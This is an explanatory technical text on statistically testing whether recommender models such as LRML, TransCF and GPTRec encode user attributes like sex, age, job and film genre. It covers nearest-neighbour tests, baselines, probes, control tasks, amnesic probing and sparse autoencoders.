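The test can find patterns that don't show up when each coordinate is examined separately. Rolke and López simulated two groups of 1,000 points in nine dimensions. Each coordinate had the same distribution in both groups, but neighbouring coordinates were correlated in only one group. With ten neighbours per point, their version of the test easily detected a correlation of 0.5, while a standard test of each coordinate separately failed completely. A heat map of average attention weights has the same weakness as the separate tests, because it shows each slice on its own.

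Using more neighbours generally helps the test detect differences. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (Kanekar, 2026) proves that the test can detect smaller differences when the number of neighbours increases with the sample size. Rolke and López suggest ten neighbours when both groups have at least 1,000 members, as both sexes do in MovieLens 1M.

Kanekar also found a problem with one-sided tests, which count only fewer links between groups than chance would produce as evidence of a difference. In nine or more dimensions, such a test can almost always detect one small difference and almost always miss another of the same size. This happens because groups can differ in spread as well as position. Members of a more spread-out group are far from each other and may have their nearest neighbours in the other group, so links between the groups can exceed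 chance even though the groups differ. A two-sided test, which also counts unusually many links as evidence, avoids the problem. Kanekar's results are for links from the first group to the second, so they don't carry over directly to the overall match rate.

Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, studied matches within each group when every point has one neighbour. One simulation had two groups of 100 points in 100 dimensions. The table shows how many standard errors, on average, each of two measures was from chance.

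| Difference between the groups | Overall matches | Matches in one group minus matches in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Centres 2 units apart | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| One group 8% more spread out | 0.23 | 3.86 |

When the groups differed in spread, the tighter group had more matches than expected by chance and the looser group had fewer. The two effects almost cancelled, so the overall match rate barely changed. A test that combined both measures detected the difference in spread about 97% of the time and the difference in position about 66% of the time.

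Chen's proofs cover groups of equal size when the number of dimensions is small relative to the sample size, roughly up to four dimensions for 6,040 points. LRML's relation vectors can vary in up to 19 directions if the model has 20 slices. But the simulation suggests the pattern also occurs in much higher dimensions, so a match rate close to chance does not prove that a model has failed to encode an attribute.

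The match rate for sex would be easy to report separately for women and men. By chance, a woman's neighbour is a woman 28.3% of the time and a man's neighbour is a man 71.7% of the time. If both rates were higher than this in LRML, women and men would tend to have different relation vectors. If only the men's rate were higher, men's vectors could be closer together, or most hubs could be men.

### Testing many attributes

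A researcher who tests five irrelevant attributes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. With 20 attributes, the chance is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For LRML's five match rates, each p-value would have to be below 1%, or an excess of about 2.3 standard errors. All five results would pass easily unless there were very strong hubs or far fewer pairs than 6,040.

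The matches that Tay and colleagues picked by hand, such as programmers with thrillers, need a stricter standard because 21 jobs and 18 genres give 378 possible combinations. About 19 of these would have p-values below 5% by chance. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.013%, which a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles could never reach because its lowest possible p-value is about 0.1%.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when attributes are correlated, as age and job are. An alternative that accounts for these correlations is to shuffle age, sex and job among users, keeping each user's three values together. For every shuffle, the researcher calculates each attribute's excess in standard errors and keeps only the largest. An attribute passes if its real excess, also in standard errors, is greater than 95% of these maximums.

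### Training the model again

A permutation test treats the trained model as fixed, so it can't show whether another training run would give the same result. Tay and colleagues tried several embedding sizes and numbers of slices, then chose the model that ranked films best on a separate development set. They reported one match rate per attribute, so their results describe one trained copy of LRML.

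Suppose five runs with different random starting numbers gave excesses for age of 3.6, 1.2, 4.4, 0.3 and 2.5 points. The average would be 2.4, and the 95% confidence interval for the average over many runs would be about 0.3 to 4.5. Tested separately, three of the runs would be clearly above chance, the 1.2-point run would be borderline, and the 0.3-point run would look like luck. A researcher who trained the model only once could have got any of these results.

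All five runs use the same 6,040 people, so their 30,200 pairs are not independent. Retraining won't reveal whether those people are unusual. To test the average excess, a researcher can apply each shuffle of the labels to all five neighbour lists, average the five match rates, and compare the average for the real labels with the averages for the shuffled ones.

### Significant but of little use

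Standard errors shrink as the sample grows, so a large enough sample makes almost any real difference significant. With a million independent pairs, the standard error for age would be 0.04 points. An excess of 0.1 points would then be significant, although it would mean only one extra match per thousand pairs.

An excess can be statistically significant without being useful for prediction. For sex, LRML's excess is about nine standard errors if there are no strong hubs, but copying the neighbour's sex is right less often than always answering "man".

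An interval around the excess is more informative than a p-value alone. If half the pairs have mutual neighbours and there are no strong hubs, the 95% interval for LRML's excess on age is roughly 2.4 to 4.9 points. Even at the top of that range, copying the neighbour's age band would give only one more correct answer per 20 users than copying a random person's.

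## Comparing with simpler models, untrained models and trained classifiers

A significant excess for job shows that people with the same job tend to have similar relation vectors in LRML, but the similarity may not depend on LRML. Programmers' ratings may overlap so much that any model, or a direct comparison of the ratings, would match them just as often. Tay and colleagues compared their match rates only with chance. Running the same test on other vectors would show how much of the excess is due to LRML.

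| Vectors to compare | What a higher match rate for LRML would rule out |
|---|---|
| Rows of the raw log | The overlaps in the log give just as many matches without a model |
| CML's embeddings | A simpler recommender trained on the same log does just as well |
| LRML before training | The model's design or the test procedure produces the matches |

### The raw log

A user's row of ones and zeros in the log is already a vector. The cosine similarity of two rows is the number of films the two users share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. In the toy example with four people and four films, Ana has two films, Ben has three and they share two, so their similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. Ben and Cara share one film, which gives 0.41. With the raw rows, 100% of people have a nearest neighbour with the same job as they do, so no trained model can do better.

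LRML's vectors can't contain information about jobs that the log lacks, but training can make that information easier to find. Suppose Eve has watched only Thriller 1 and Finn only Thriller 2, so their rows have a similarity of zero. Because Ana and Ben watched both thrillers, training tends to move the two films' vectors closer together, and Eve's and Finn's vectors with them. If LRML's match rate were higher than the raw rate, this kind of indirect link would be a likely reason.

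The raw log could be a hard baseline to beat. *Encoded but Exposed* cites earlier work that inferred users' sex from their ratings, using only a small group of users whose sex was known. A recommender's output can also reveal users' attributes. The classifiers in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* used the lists of films recommended to MovieLens 1M users, without using the recommender's internals. At best, they got the age band right for 46.5% of users and the job right for 21.4%.

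A majority-class baseline always guesses the most common value, so whether those figures beat it depends on how common that value is. Tay and colleagues' chance match rate puts an upper limit on that share. If one of the seven age bands has a share *p*, the chance match rate is at least *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/6, which reaches the published 22.17% when *p* is 40.3%. No band can be larger than that, so 46.5% beats the baseline by at least six points if the test users had the usual mix of ages. For job, the same calculation allows a largest share of up to 34%, so we can't tell whether 21.4% beats the baseline.

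### A simpler trained model

CML learns from the same log with a similar loss, but it has no memory slices. If the nearest neighbours among CML's user embeddings also matched on job 20% of the time, the memory would not explain LRML's 20.06%. Tay and colleagues reported that CML ranks films nearly as well as LRML on MovieLens 1M, but they did not report how often its neighbours match on job.

Comparing user-film pairs is harder because CML has no relation vector. A researcher can subtract the film's embedding from the user's, but this puts CML at a disadvantage because training moves users towards their films, so the subtraction cancels much of what the two embeddings have in common. Suppose a user is at (0.60, 0.20) and a thriller is at (0.58, 0.23), in a region full of thrillers. The difference, (0.02, −0.03), doesn't show which region they were in. Putting the two embeddings side by side,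 as (0.60, 0.20, 0.58, 0.23), would keep all the information.

LRML's user embeddings are another useful comparison. If they matched on job as often as the relation vectors do, the relation vectors would only reflect what the embeddings already contained.

### LRML before training

Tay and colleagues note that LRML's attention weights start out almost equal. This is inevitable because the researchers draw every initial parameter at random with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

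1. Each raw score is a sum of terms that multiply a number from the user, a number from the film and a number from the key. Each term is typically about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth.
2. With 100 numbers per embedding, the sum of 100 such terms has a standard deviation of √100 millionths, or 0.00001.
3. In the softmax, *e* to the power of 0.00001 is 1.00001.
4. With 20 slices, every attention weight is therefore 0.05 to within about a millionth.

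Before training, a heat map of these weights would be blank for star ratings, dates, and the last digit of the user's ID number. Training spreads the weights out, so nearly any heat map made afterwards would differ from the blank one, even if the spread had nothing to do with how users felt about films. The untrained model is therefore a weak control for the heat maps.

It works no better for nearest neighbours. When all the attention weights are nearly equal, every relation vector is nearly the plain average of the slices. The cosine similarity between two of them then differs from 1 by about one part in ten billion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the "nearest" neighbour would depend on how the software breaks ties.

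A better control would use random parameters of about the same size as the trained ones. Different films would then get visibly different attention weights by chance. Since some films attract mostly high ratings, the average weights could still differ between the one-star and five-star columns. Repeating this with many random models would show how strong a trend can arise in this way.

### Why untrained models are a harder test for language models

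*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested whether BERT, a language model, encodes the sentiment of film reviews. For each of BERT's layers, the researchers trained a classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers for the trained model all did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than those for the random copies.

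This can happen because words such as "awful" are in the input, and a random network can pass them on in a scrambled but usable form. LRML's inputs are serial numbers, which contain no information about sex or job. An untrained recommender of this kind should therefore score no better than chance. *EXTRACT* found this for MovieLens users' sex and age, which its untrained embeddings predicted with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between two equal groups.

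A partly random model can be more informative. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, regression models predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's vectors for their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones. The equivalent test for LRML would keep the trained user and film embeddings but replace the keys and slices with random ones of the same size. If the match rates hardly changed, the matches would not come from what the memory had learned.

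### Trained probes

A trained probe is a classifier that learns to predict a hidden attribute from a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. For a vector *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probability is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). Researchers fit the weights on data from some users and measure accuracy on data from others.

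A probe can find an attribute that nearest neighbours miss. Suppose four users have these vectors.

| User | Vector | Nearest neighbour | Same sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (−6, 1) | Man 1 | No |
| Man 1 | (−5, −1) | Woman 1 | No |
| Woman 2 | (5, 1) | Man 2 | No |
| Man 2 | (6, −1) | Woman 2 | No |

The first number varies so much that it determines which people are closest to each other, and the match rate is zero by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. But the second number is positive for women and negative for men. A probe with weights (0, 3) gives the women a 95% probability of being women and the men 5%, so it classifies everyone correctly.

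Dividing the first number by 10 changes the match rate from zero to 100%, while the same probe is still right every time. Probes are therefore less sensitive than match rates to the choice of distance. Probes also estimate more directly how well an outsider could guess an attribute, since an outsider could train one.

The disadvantage of a probe is that it can learn the attribute by itself. With 100 users and 100 numbers per vector, a linear probe can usually fit any labels exactly, even random ones. Testing on new users exposes this, but only if none of their data was used to train the probe. Suppose each user has ten pairs in the data, and every pair's vector contains a random code that identifies the user. If the pairs are split at random, a flexible probe can memorise which codes belong to programmers and recognise them in the test set. The model would then appear to have encoded users'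 jobs, although it had encoded only their identities.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

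Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the memorisation task, so a high selectivity means that the probe does much better on the real task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

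The larger neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was almost as accurate on random ones. Shrinking it made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common method that switches off random parts of a network during training, did not make it more selective.

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare ELMo with an untrained network. A linear probe reached nearly the same accuracy on both, 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. They concluded that the probe relied more on recognising words with the untrained network, and drew on more general information from ELMo's second layer.

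A control task for film genre would assign each film a random genre and use it in every pair containing that film. A probe would then try to predict that genre from LRML's relation vectors. The highest expected accuracy is the share of test pairs whose films also appear in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 90% of test pairs had films that appeared in training and there were ten equally common genres, a probe could score 91% even if the vectors contained nothing about real genres.

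### Objections and later methods

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag is always the same, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. The paper proposes changing the vectors instead of the labels, by comparing how much the full vector reveals about the part of speech with how much a simplified version reveals, such as one that only identifies the word. For LRML, this would mean comparing the relation vector with the film's embedding alone.

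*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If half of 1,000 users are women and the vectors don't help predict which, this takes 1,000 bits. A probe that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 reduces the total to 152, since each label then takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152, bits. The method also counts bits for the probe itself, so a complicated probe that memorises the labels saves little overall.

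Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that asks a language model for the attribute through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since a vector that identifies the word also helps.

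Control tasks are still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents accuracy on them as the baseline for a probe's accuracy on the real task. But some researchers now prevent memorisation when they split the data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, used no control tasks because its probe was linear and no word appeared in both the training and test sets. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used control tasks but also split its data so that no two- or three-word sequence in the test sets appeared in training.

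For a recommender, the most useful variation may come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predict whether an internal state, taken from one point in a language model's reasoning, will help the model reach the right answer. Since states from early points help more often, a probe could do well just by recognising the state's position. The researchers therefore ran one control that gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another that shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 of their main probes beat the second control.

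The same pair of controls would work for star ratings, with films in place of positions. Giving each film a single random rating would show how well the probe can identify films. Shuffling the real ratings among the users who rated each film would show whether the probe can distinguish people who liked a film from people who disliked it.

### TransCF: predicting ratings

Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Translational Metric Learning*, used probes to compare their recommender, TransCF, with CML. Like LRML, TransCF scores a pair by adding a vector *r*, which they call a translation vector, to the user's embedding and measuring the distance to the item. TransCF calculates *r* without LRML's memory or attention. It averages the embeddings of all the items the user interacted with, and those of all the users who interacted with the item, then multiplies the two averages entry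 by entry. If the averages are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), *r* is (0.20, 0.30).

Both models were trained without ratings. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, then predicted each rating from the vector for that user-item pair. CML has no translation vector, so the forest used the user's embedding minus the item's.

The datasets were Ciao (product reviews), Amazon (reviews of phones and accessories), Book-Crossing (book ratings) and Flixster (film ratings). The last column shows how common the most common rating is in the full dataset.

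| Dataset | Random guessing | CML | TransCF | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciao | 19.9% | 50.3% | 53.0% | 49.7% |
| Amazon | 20.1% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 56.5% |
| Book-Crossing | 13.8% | 39.1% | 43.7% | 24.5% |
| Flixster | 10.0% | 20.5% | 23.4% | 19.6% |

CML achieves most of the gain over random guessing that makes TransCF seem to encode a great deal about ratings. On Ciao, TransCF beats guessing by 33.1 percentage points and CML by 30.4, or 92% as much. CML's gain is 98% of TransCF's on Amazon, 85% on Book-Crossing and 78% on Flixster. Park and colleagues also tried subtracting TransCF's own item embeddings from its user embeddings, and the results were within one percentage point of CML's.

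In a second check, which did not involve a probe, Park and colleagues counted how often adding *r* moved a user closer to an item the user had rated. If *r* reflects how much people like things, this should happen more often at higher ratings. On Flixster, the share rose from 19.9% at three stars to 27.2% at five. It also rose on Book-Crossing, from 52.7% at a rating of 5 to 58.8% at a rating of 10. The share did not rise on Ciao or Amazon, and on Ciao it was highest for one-star ratings. Park and colleagues suggest that a five-point scale, with most ratings at four or five, gives the model too little information.

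### Could the probe just be guessing the most common rating?

CML's scores on Ciao and Flixster are only slightly higher than a probe could get by always guessing the most common rating, without learning anything from the vectors. On Ciao, always guessing five stars would score 49.7%, and CML scored 50.3%. On Flixster, always guessing the most common rating would score 19.6%, and CML scored 20.5%.

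However, Park and colleagues state that they sampled the same number of pairs with each rating. If so, always answering "five" would be right only 20% of the time on Ciao, and CML's 50.3% accuracy would be strong evidence that even a simple recommender encodes ratings.

Picking one of five ratings at random is right 20% of the time however the ratings are distributed, so the random-guessing column can't show whether the classes were balanced. The other two datasets give mixed evidence. On Book-Crossing, CML scores almost 15 points above the most common rating's share, so majority guessing can't explain its score. On Amazon, it scores six points below that share. This could happen even if the classes weren't balanced, because a forest trained on useless vectors would predict some ratings other than five and lose accuracy.

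Whether the classes were balanced affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to TransCF. If they were, CML had 92% of TransCF's gain over chance on Ciao. If they were not, CML was 0.6 points above the majority-class baseline and TransCF was 3.3 points above it, so most of the gain over that baseline would be TransCF's. Park and colleagues' explicit statement is better evidence than a near match on two datasets, but separate accuracies for each rating would settle the question, because a probe that always answers "five" is right about every five-star pair and wrong about all the others.

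### TransCF: predicting categories

Park and colleagues also used random forests to predict an item's category, choosing among the ten most common categories in each dataset. They tested the vectors for user-item pairs, then the item embeddings alone.

| Vector given to the probe | Ciao | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| CML, user minus item | 67.86% | 54.26% |
| TransCF, user minus item | 67.27% | 54.85% |
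| TransCF, translation vector | 80.97% | 81.24% |
| CML, item embedding | 80.41% | 47.94% |
| TransCF, item embedding | 81.61% | 47.90% |

Random guessing scored about 10% in each test. TransCF's translation vectors beat CML's differences by 13 points on Ciao and 27 on Amazon, a much larger advantage than they had for ratings. The two models' item embeddings were almost equally informative, so Park and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the translation vectors.

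The results for Ciao also have a simpler explanation. A probe on CML's item embeddings scored 80.41%, about the same as a probe on TransCF's translation vectors. CML's item embeddings therefore contained the information, and subtracting the item from the user seems to have hidden it. Giving the probe CML's user and item embeddings side by side would be a fairer comparison.

The Amazon result is more puzzling, because category is a property of the item, yet the translation vector for a user-item pair predicted it far better than the item's own embedding did. One possible reason is that the same items appeared in the probe's training data.

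Park and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. They do not mention keeping all of an item's pairs in the same part. If they split the pairs at random, then for any test pair, every other pair with the same item has an 80% chance of being in the training data. With three such pairs, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one is in the training data. Before balancing, the Amazon data had about 18 interactions per item.

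The tests on item embeddings don't have this problem, because each item appears only once. Suppose the probe gets 47.9% of new items right, as in that test, and all the items it has already seen. It would reach 81.24% if only 64% of the test pairs contained items it had seen, since 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.479 is about 0.81.

CML's differences also contain the item's embedding, so a probe could recognise items from them. But TransCF may make this easier, because every translation vector for an item contains the same item average, multiplied by a user average. If most users have similar averages, the products for one item will be similar. For example, an item average of (0.2, −0.3) gives (0.10, −0.12) with a user average of (0.5, 0.4), and (0.12, −0.12) with (0.6, 0.4). CML subtracts the item's embedding from individual user embeddings, which may vary much more.

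Memorisation is one possible explanation, but there are others. The average embedding of everyone who bought a phone case might reveal the category better than the phone case's own embedding. The probe also had fewer examples to learn from in the item test, because there are fewer items than pairs. Keeping all pairs with the same item in one fold would show how much of the 81.24% remains for unfamiliar items. Or a control task that assigns each item a random category would show how well the forest can identify individual items.

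The rating tests need similar care with both users and items, because a forest that can identify a generous user or a widely admired product can often predict the rating.

### An untrained TransCF would be a strong baseline

Unlike LRML, TransCF uses the log every time it computes *r*. Even before training, a user's average depends on which items the user interacted with. In the toy example, suppose the four films have high-dimensional random vectors. Such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so Ana's and Ben's averages have a cosine similarity of about 0.82, the same as their rows in the log. Cara and Dev watched the same two films, so their averages are identical. The nearest neighbours therefore match on job before any training.

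The same happens with items, because products that share many buyers have similar averages. A probe might therefore predict categories quite well from an untrained TransCF. Park and colleagues did not report this baseline. Another useful check would be to put CML's trained embeddings through TransCF's formula for *r*. If the resulting vectors predicted categories as well as TransCF's do, the averaging would explain TransCF's accuracy, and training with translation vectors would have added nothing.

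Park and colleagues argue that the information encoded in the translation vectors helps explain why TransCF recommended better than CML on all seven of their datasets. Tran and colleagues later found that CML did better than TransCF on four other datasets. On a large MovieLens dataset, 7.0% of TransCF's top-ten recommendations were correct, compared with 14.9% for CML and 16.4% for LRML. Tran and colleagues did not probe the vectors, so their results don't contradict the category results, but they weaken the evidence that encoding more information goes with better recommendations.

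### EXTRACT: comparing true and shuffled pairings

*EXTRACT* tested user embeddings on MovieLens 1M. Its model learned from the star ratings, but the researchers left out users' sex, age and job. In a companion paper, *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) also state that their MovieLens embeddings used no demographic attributes.

The researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the users in each test and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They had balanced the groups first, so 50% is a fair baseline for the 73% accuracy on sex mentioned earlier. Accuracy was 72% and 68% in two tests for age, and 59% for job. The job test had only two classes, so its result can't be compared with LRML's match rate across 21 jobs. Each user has only one embedding, so the probes could not succeed by recognising users from training.

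Another test used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the attributes and the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that correlate most strongly. Because the method adjusts so many weights, it will find some correlation even in unrelated data. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test, repeating the analysis on 100 random pairings of users and attributes. The true pairing gave a higher correlation than all 100 random pairings.

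They also tested whether embeddings are sums of demographic parts. They divided users into 14 groups by sex and age and averaged the embeddings in each group. They looked for one vector per sex and one per age band, so that each group's average would equal its sex vector plus its age vector. A second version added job, which gave the 241 groups mentioned earlier.

| Attributes and measure | True pairing | 100 shuffled pairings |
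|---|---|---|
| Sex and age: error | 0.47 | 1.11 to 2.11 |
| Sex and age: cosine similarity | 99.8% | 96.5% to 99.0% |
| Sex and age: groups identified | 79% | 0% to 14% |
| Sex, age and job: error | 17.87 | 18.90 to 19.56 |
| Sex, age and job: cosine similarity | 97.1% | 96.2% to 96.8% |
| Sex, age and job: groups identified | 23% | 0% to 8% |

The cosine similarity of 99.8% is not impressive on its own, because shuffled attributes reached up to 99.0%. They probably scored this high because all the group averages have a large part in common. The number of groups identified from the reconstructed embeddings separates the true and shuffled pairings much better, and also shows how much weaker the result becomes when job is included.

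These results are for group averages, with about 430 users in a typical group for sex and age. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so one person's embedding may be far from the sum of a vector for "woman" and a vector for "25 to 34". The 73% accuracy for sex is a better guide to what the embeddings reveal about individuals.

The comparisons with shuffled pairings and untrained embeddings are strong evidence that the trained embeddings encode sex and age. But the researchers did not report a probe trained directly on users' ratings. If a probe on the raw ratings of the same users also reached 73%, the model would have compressed the information into fewer numbers without making it easier to extract.

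## Whether the model uses the attributes it encodes

Probes predicted MovieLens users' sex from the *EXTRACT* embeddings with 73% accuracy, but the recommender computes scores from the embeddings in its own way and may not use the numbers that the probes used.

Suppose LRML gave every man 0.2 and every woman −0.2 in one position of the user embedding, while every film and every memory slice had 0 there. Anyone could then read every user's sex from the embeddings. But the user's number times the film's number is 0, so this position doesn't affect the attention weights. It adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the score of every film for every user, so the ranking of films stays the same.

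LRML is unlikely to end up exactly like this. The 0.04 cancels out when training compares two films for the same user, so training would not push men's and women's numbers apart. LRML starts with random numbers and learns only through its scores, so information about users gets into the embeddings because it affected some score during training. It is quite possible, though, that an attribute is easy to read from the embeddings but has little effect on which films rank highest.

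*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects and reports both kinds of mismatch between what probes can read and what the model uses. These models keep a vector for each patch of the image at every layer. In the last layer, probes could accurately read the count from the patches that showed objects, but replacing those patches' vectors with ones from another image didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors did change the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count. So a weak probe result doesn't rule out that the model uses the attribute.

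A recommender that learns only from a log of behaviour can use sex only through patterns that go with it, such as watching many romances. If a man and a woman had identical records in the log, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. Whether using such patterns counts as using sex or using taste is partly a matter of definition, but researchers can still change the pattern inside the model and see whether the recommendations change.

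### Removing an attribute

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct test, which is to delete the attribute from the internal vector and let the model carry on. A linear probe supplies a direction *w* along which the attribute varies. The researcher subtracts the part of the vector *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

With *h* = (1, 2) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *h*·*w* is 2.2 and ‖*w*‖² is 1, so *h*′ is (−0.32, 0.24). The product of *h*′ and *w* is zero, as it is for every user, so this probe can no longer tell users apart. A new probe may find the attribute along another direction, so researchers often repeat the procedure until new probes fail. If removing these directions hardly changes the model's output, the output probably didn't depend much on the attribute.

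A change in the output is harder to interpret, since deleting anything from a vector may do damage. A common control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. This control can be too lenient. In a space of 100 dimensions, one random direction accounts for about 1% of the variation on average, whereas the direction for sex might account for 10%. A stricter control would remove random directions until the same amount of variation was gone.

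*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated-probe method of removing an attribute with two more precise methods in three cases. In two of them, random deletion harmed the model more than the repeated-probe method did, so the harm from that method was not evidence that the model needed the attribute. This did not happen with the two more precise methods.

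The same researchers also gave the deleted property back to the model to see whether its performance recovered. This check would be useful for recommenders, because removing the direction for sex might also remove information about whether a user likes romances, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. If telling the model each user's sex restored the accuracy, sex was the missing information; otherwise, the deletion probably removed something else too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists imperfect deletion as a general weakness of the approach.

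*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of readable information that seems to matter little. It studies a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the model's two internal states, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as the random controls. Altering a whole state had a much larger effect.

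Their results also depended on how they measured the output. When they disabled one of the states at every step, the accuracy of individual symbols barely changed, but the rate of valid paths fell by 32.5%. Similarly, a recommender's hit rate might stay the same even if half of the films on each list changed, so a researcher should compare the lists themselves as well as their accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders

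A probe needs labels to find a direction. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without any. It is a small network that takes a model's activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes an input, and re-expresses them as a longer list of features. Only a few features should be active, meaning above zero, for any one input. The network then rebuilds the original activations from the features:

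*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *W*′*h* + *b*′.

Here *x* is the vector of activations, *h* is the list of features, *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *W*′, *b* and *b*′ to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *h*ᵢ. The first term penalises differences between *x* and *x̂*, and the second penalises large feature values.

Suppose a recommender describes films with two numbers. The first is positive for horror and negative for musicals, and the second is positive for war films and negative for romances. Four features can give each genre its own direction. A war film at (0, 2) then has an activation of 2 on the war feature and 0 on the rest. Activations of 3 for war and 1 for romance would also give (0, 2), since 3 − 1 = 2, but they add up to 4 instead of 2. The penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the simpler description.

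In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the *k* largest features instead of a sparsity penalty, which also shrinks features that should be active. They applied it to the user vectors of several kinds of recommender and generated descriptions of the features with keyword statistics and a language model. They then tested whether the descriptions could predict when a feature would be active in new cases. Human experts rated the descriptions' relevance at 3.89 out of 4 on average. Naming features afterwards can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but comparing features with labels withheld from training is closer to the tests on LRML.

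### Matching features to genres

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues made that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025). They trained two recommenders, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, to predict a user's next item from their earlier ones. Both were trained on MovieLens-20M, a larger dataset from the same series as MovieLens 1M, and GPTRec was also trained on a music dataset, Music4All. The models received only the interactions, with no genres or titles.

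They used 60% of the training users for the recommender and the other 40% for the sparse autoencoder, which turned 64 activations into 2,048 features. They then matched features to genres.

1. Run the histories of new users through the recommender and record every feature's activation at each film.
2. Calculate the correlation between each feature's activation and each genre, coded as 1 if the film has that genre and 0 if not.
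3. For each genre, keep the feature with the highest correlation.

The table shows some of the results for GPTRec on films. The last column is the share of cases with that genre in which the feature was active.

| Genre | Correlation | Active when the genre is present |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.708 | 88.5% |
| Science fiction | 0.637 | 86.8% |
| Animation | 0.598 | 90.1% |
| Comedy | 0.437 | 55.0% |
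| Western | 0.436 | 57.6% |
| Drama | 0.315 | 36.9% |
| Crime | 0.290 | 34.3% |
| Average of all 19 genres | 0.438 | 57.1% |

Narrow genres tended to have better matches than broad ones. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that genres such as drama and action occur in too many different contexts for one feature to cover them.

They repeated the matching with the original 64 activations, often called neurons, in place of the features.

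| Recommender and data | Average for the best neurons | Average for the best features |
|---|---|---|
| GPTRec, films | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| BERT4Rec, films | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| GPTRec, music | 0.16 | 0.32 |

In GPTRec, the best feature correlated more strongly than the best neuron with every film genre except adventure. Chance explains only a small part of this difference. The best of 2,048 features is more likely than the best of 64 neurons to match a genre by chance, but if the data were equivalent to 1,000 independent films, the highest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.11 among the features and 0.07 among the neurons.

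The features were sparse only relative to their total number. About 102 were active at a time, which is 5% of the features but more than the 64 neurons they replaced. They still kept nearly all the information the recommender needed. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the next film was in the top ten 17.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% with the original activations.

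Klenitskiy and colleagues also found features for 1980s films, Japanese animation and the *Star Wars* series, and matched features to actors and directors. The best features had an average correlation of 0.52 with directors, compared with 0.13 for the best neurons. These correlations don't necessarily show that the model groups films by director, because some features respond almost entirely to one popular film. If that film accounts for half of all interactions with its director's films, a feature that responds only to that film has a correlation of about 0.7 (the square root of a half) with the director. The horror feature can't be responding to just one film, since it was active in nearly nine tenths of horror cases.

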